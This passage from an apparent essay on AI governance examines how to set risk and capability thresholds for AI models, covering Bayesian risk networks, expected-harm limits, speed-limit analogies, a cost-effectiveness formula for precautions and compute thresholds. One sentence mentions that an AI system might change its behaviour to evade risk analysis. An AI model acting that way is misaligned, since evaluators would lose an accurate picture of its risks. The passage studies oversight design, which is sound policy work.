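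No test of an AI model could show whether that arrow belongs in the network. To find out, analysts would have to study criminals.

### Whether probability brings back a single number

In one sense, a risk limit provides the single scale that capability lacks. The probability of a specified harm within a specified period is one number with a true zero, so a risk of 2 percent is twice a risk of 1 percent. A regulator can also add up the expected deaths from different dangers.

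Setting a safe limit is harder because disasters differ in severity. A one in 1,000 chance of 100 deaths and a one in ten million chance of a million deaths both come to 0.1 expected deaths, but many people would consider the second worse. Regulators therefore often set a series of limits, with lower probabilities for larger disasters. One model might then break the limit for small disasters and another the limit for large ones. Which model is more dangerous would depend on how people weigh the two kinds of disaster, but the separate limits would make clear what they disagreed about.

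A larger problem is that the risk estimate depends partly on the analyst. In the phishing example, two careful people could agree on every test result and report risks of 6 and 23 percent. The network also still needs capability thresholds, since someone has to decide when an email counts as "expert". This is less of a problem there, because analysts who can't agree whether a model has reached expert level can give each state a probability of 50 percent, whereas a developer with a single capability threshold has to choose.

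Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that such a network is hard to check, because no data exist on the intolerable outcomes it is meant to predict. They suggest indirect tests, such as checking whether the network would have predicted known incidents from the information available beforehand. Analysts have used Bayesian networks for other rare accidents, including ship collisions and failures that spread through chemical plants. But those fields have a longer history of smaller accidents to learn from, and an AI system, unlike a ship or a chemical plant, might change its behaviour to evade the analysis.

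*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that an estimate for a rare or novel catastrophe may suggest "a very broad plausible range" instead of a clear line. Suppose the limit is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per year, and reasonable models give answers from one in 10,000 to one in ten million. The calculation then doesn't settle whether the AI is safe. The developer could require even the highest plausible estimate to fall below the limit, but this is another worst-case limit, applied to models of the world instead of conditions in it. It has the same drawback, because someone can always propose a more alarming model.

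The network does help people find out what they disagree about. An analyst can change one probability at a time to see which ones affect the result. If the result hardly depends on how well the AI writes but depends heavily on which companies have good filters, more tests of its writing are a waste of money. But no calculation can determine how much risk is too much. Jackson and colleagues call this a "societal, not statistical, challenge". Most of the people at risk from a cyberattack don't decide whether to release the AI.

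### When a conventional line is enough

A speed limit saves lives without marking the point where danger begins, and a pragmatist might argue that a capability line can do the same. On this view, developers should pick a reasonable line and enforce it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* similarly calls for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety when data are limited.

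This is a strong argument, and it holds even if T isn't a real quantity. If risk rises gradually with speed, a limit of 50 kilometres an hour does nearly as much good as a limit of 48, so agreeing on a number the police can enforce matters more than finding exactly the right one.

It is even possible to choose a line sensibly without knowing where danger begins. Suppose a catastrophe would cost L, a precaution costs c, and the precaution would prevent a share e of the risk. If cost is all that matters, the precaution is worth taking when the probability of catastrophe is at least

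$$p = \frac{c}{eL}$$

For a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion, the figure in one of Karnofsky's criteria for tripwires, a fully effective precaution that costs $10 million is worthwhile once the probability of catastrophe reaches one in 10,000. A delay that costs $1 billion is worthwhile only once the probability reaches one in 100. If either precaution works only half the time, the probability has to be twice as high. A developer should therefore have several thresholds, with cheap precautions starting early and expensive ones later, and no single one would be the threshold for catastrophe. The probabilities are uncertain, but a rough estimate may be enough to show that a cheap precaution is overdue.

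Koessler and colleagues recommend a similar approach for training compute, which companies and governments can measure early enough to use as a first filter for models that need a closer look. If a harmless model is above the line, its developer has to do some extra testing. Being below the line doesn't mean a model is safe.

Conventional lines work best as triggers for action, but they mislead people who treat them as proof of safety. A driver who keeps to the speed limit in thick fog may still kill someone. Traffic law therefore also bans careless and drunk driving at any speed. An AI company that stays within a capability limit could likewise have a general duty to act on other signs of danger, such as unexpected behaviour by an agent.

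A limit also becomes less useful if people can keep the measured quantity low while the danger grows. A driver can't easily make a car more deadly without going faster or using a heavier vehicle. But a company could keep a model under a limit on general capability while training it intensively in virology, or leave the model unchanged and give its users thousands of copies. Regulators would have to keep checking that the measurement still tracked the danger, and change it when it didn't.

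Road authorities can correct speed limits from experience, because they can see from each year's crashes where a limit is too high. Governments can't wait for a series of AI catastrophes before correcting limits on AI. They would have to learn from near misses and smaller harms, which is why Koessler and colleagues want companies and regulators to start recording them.
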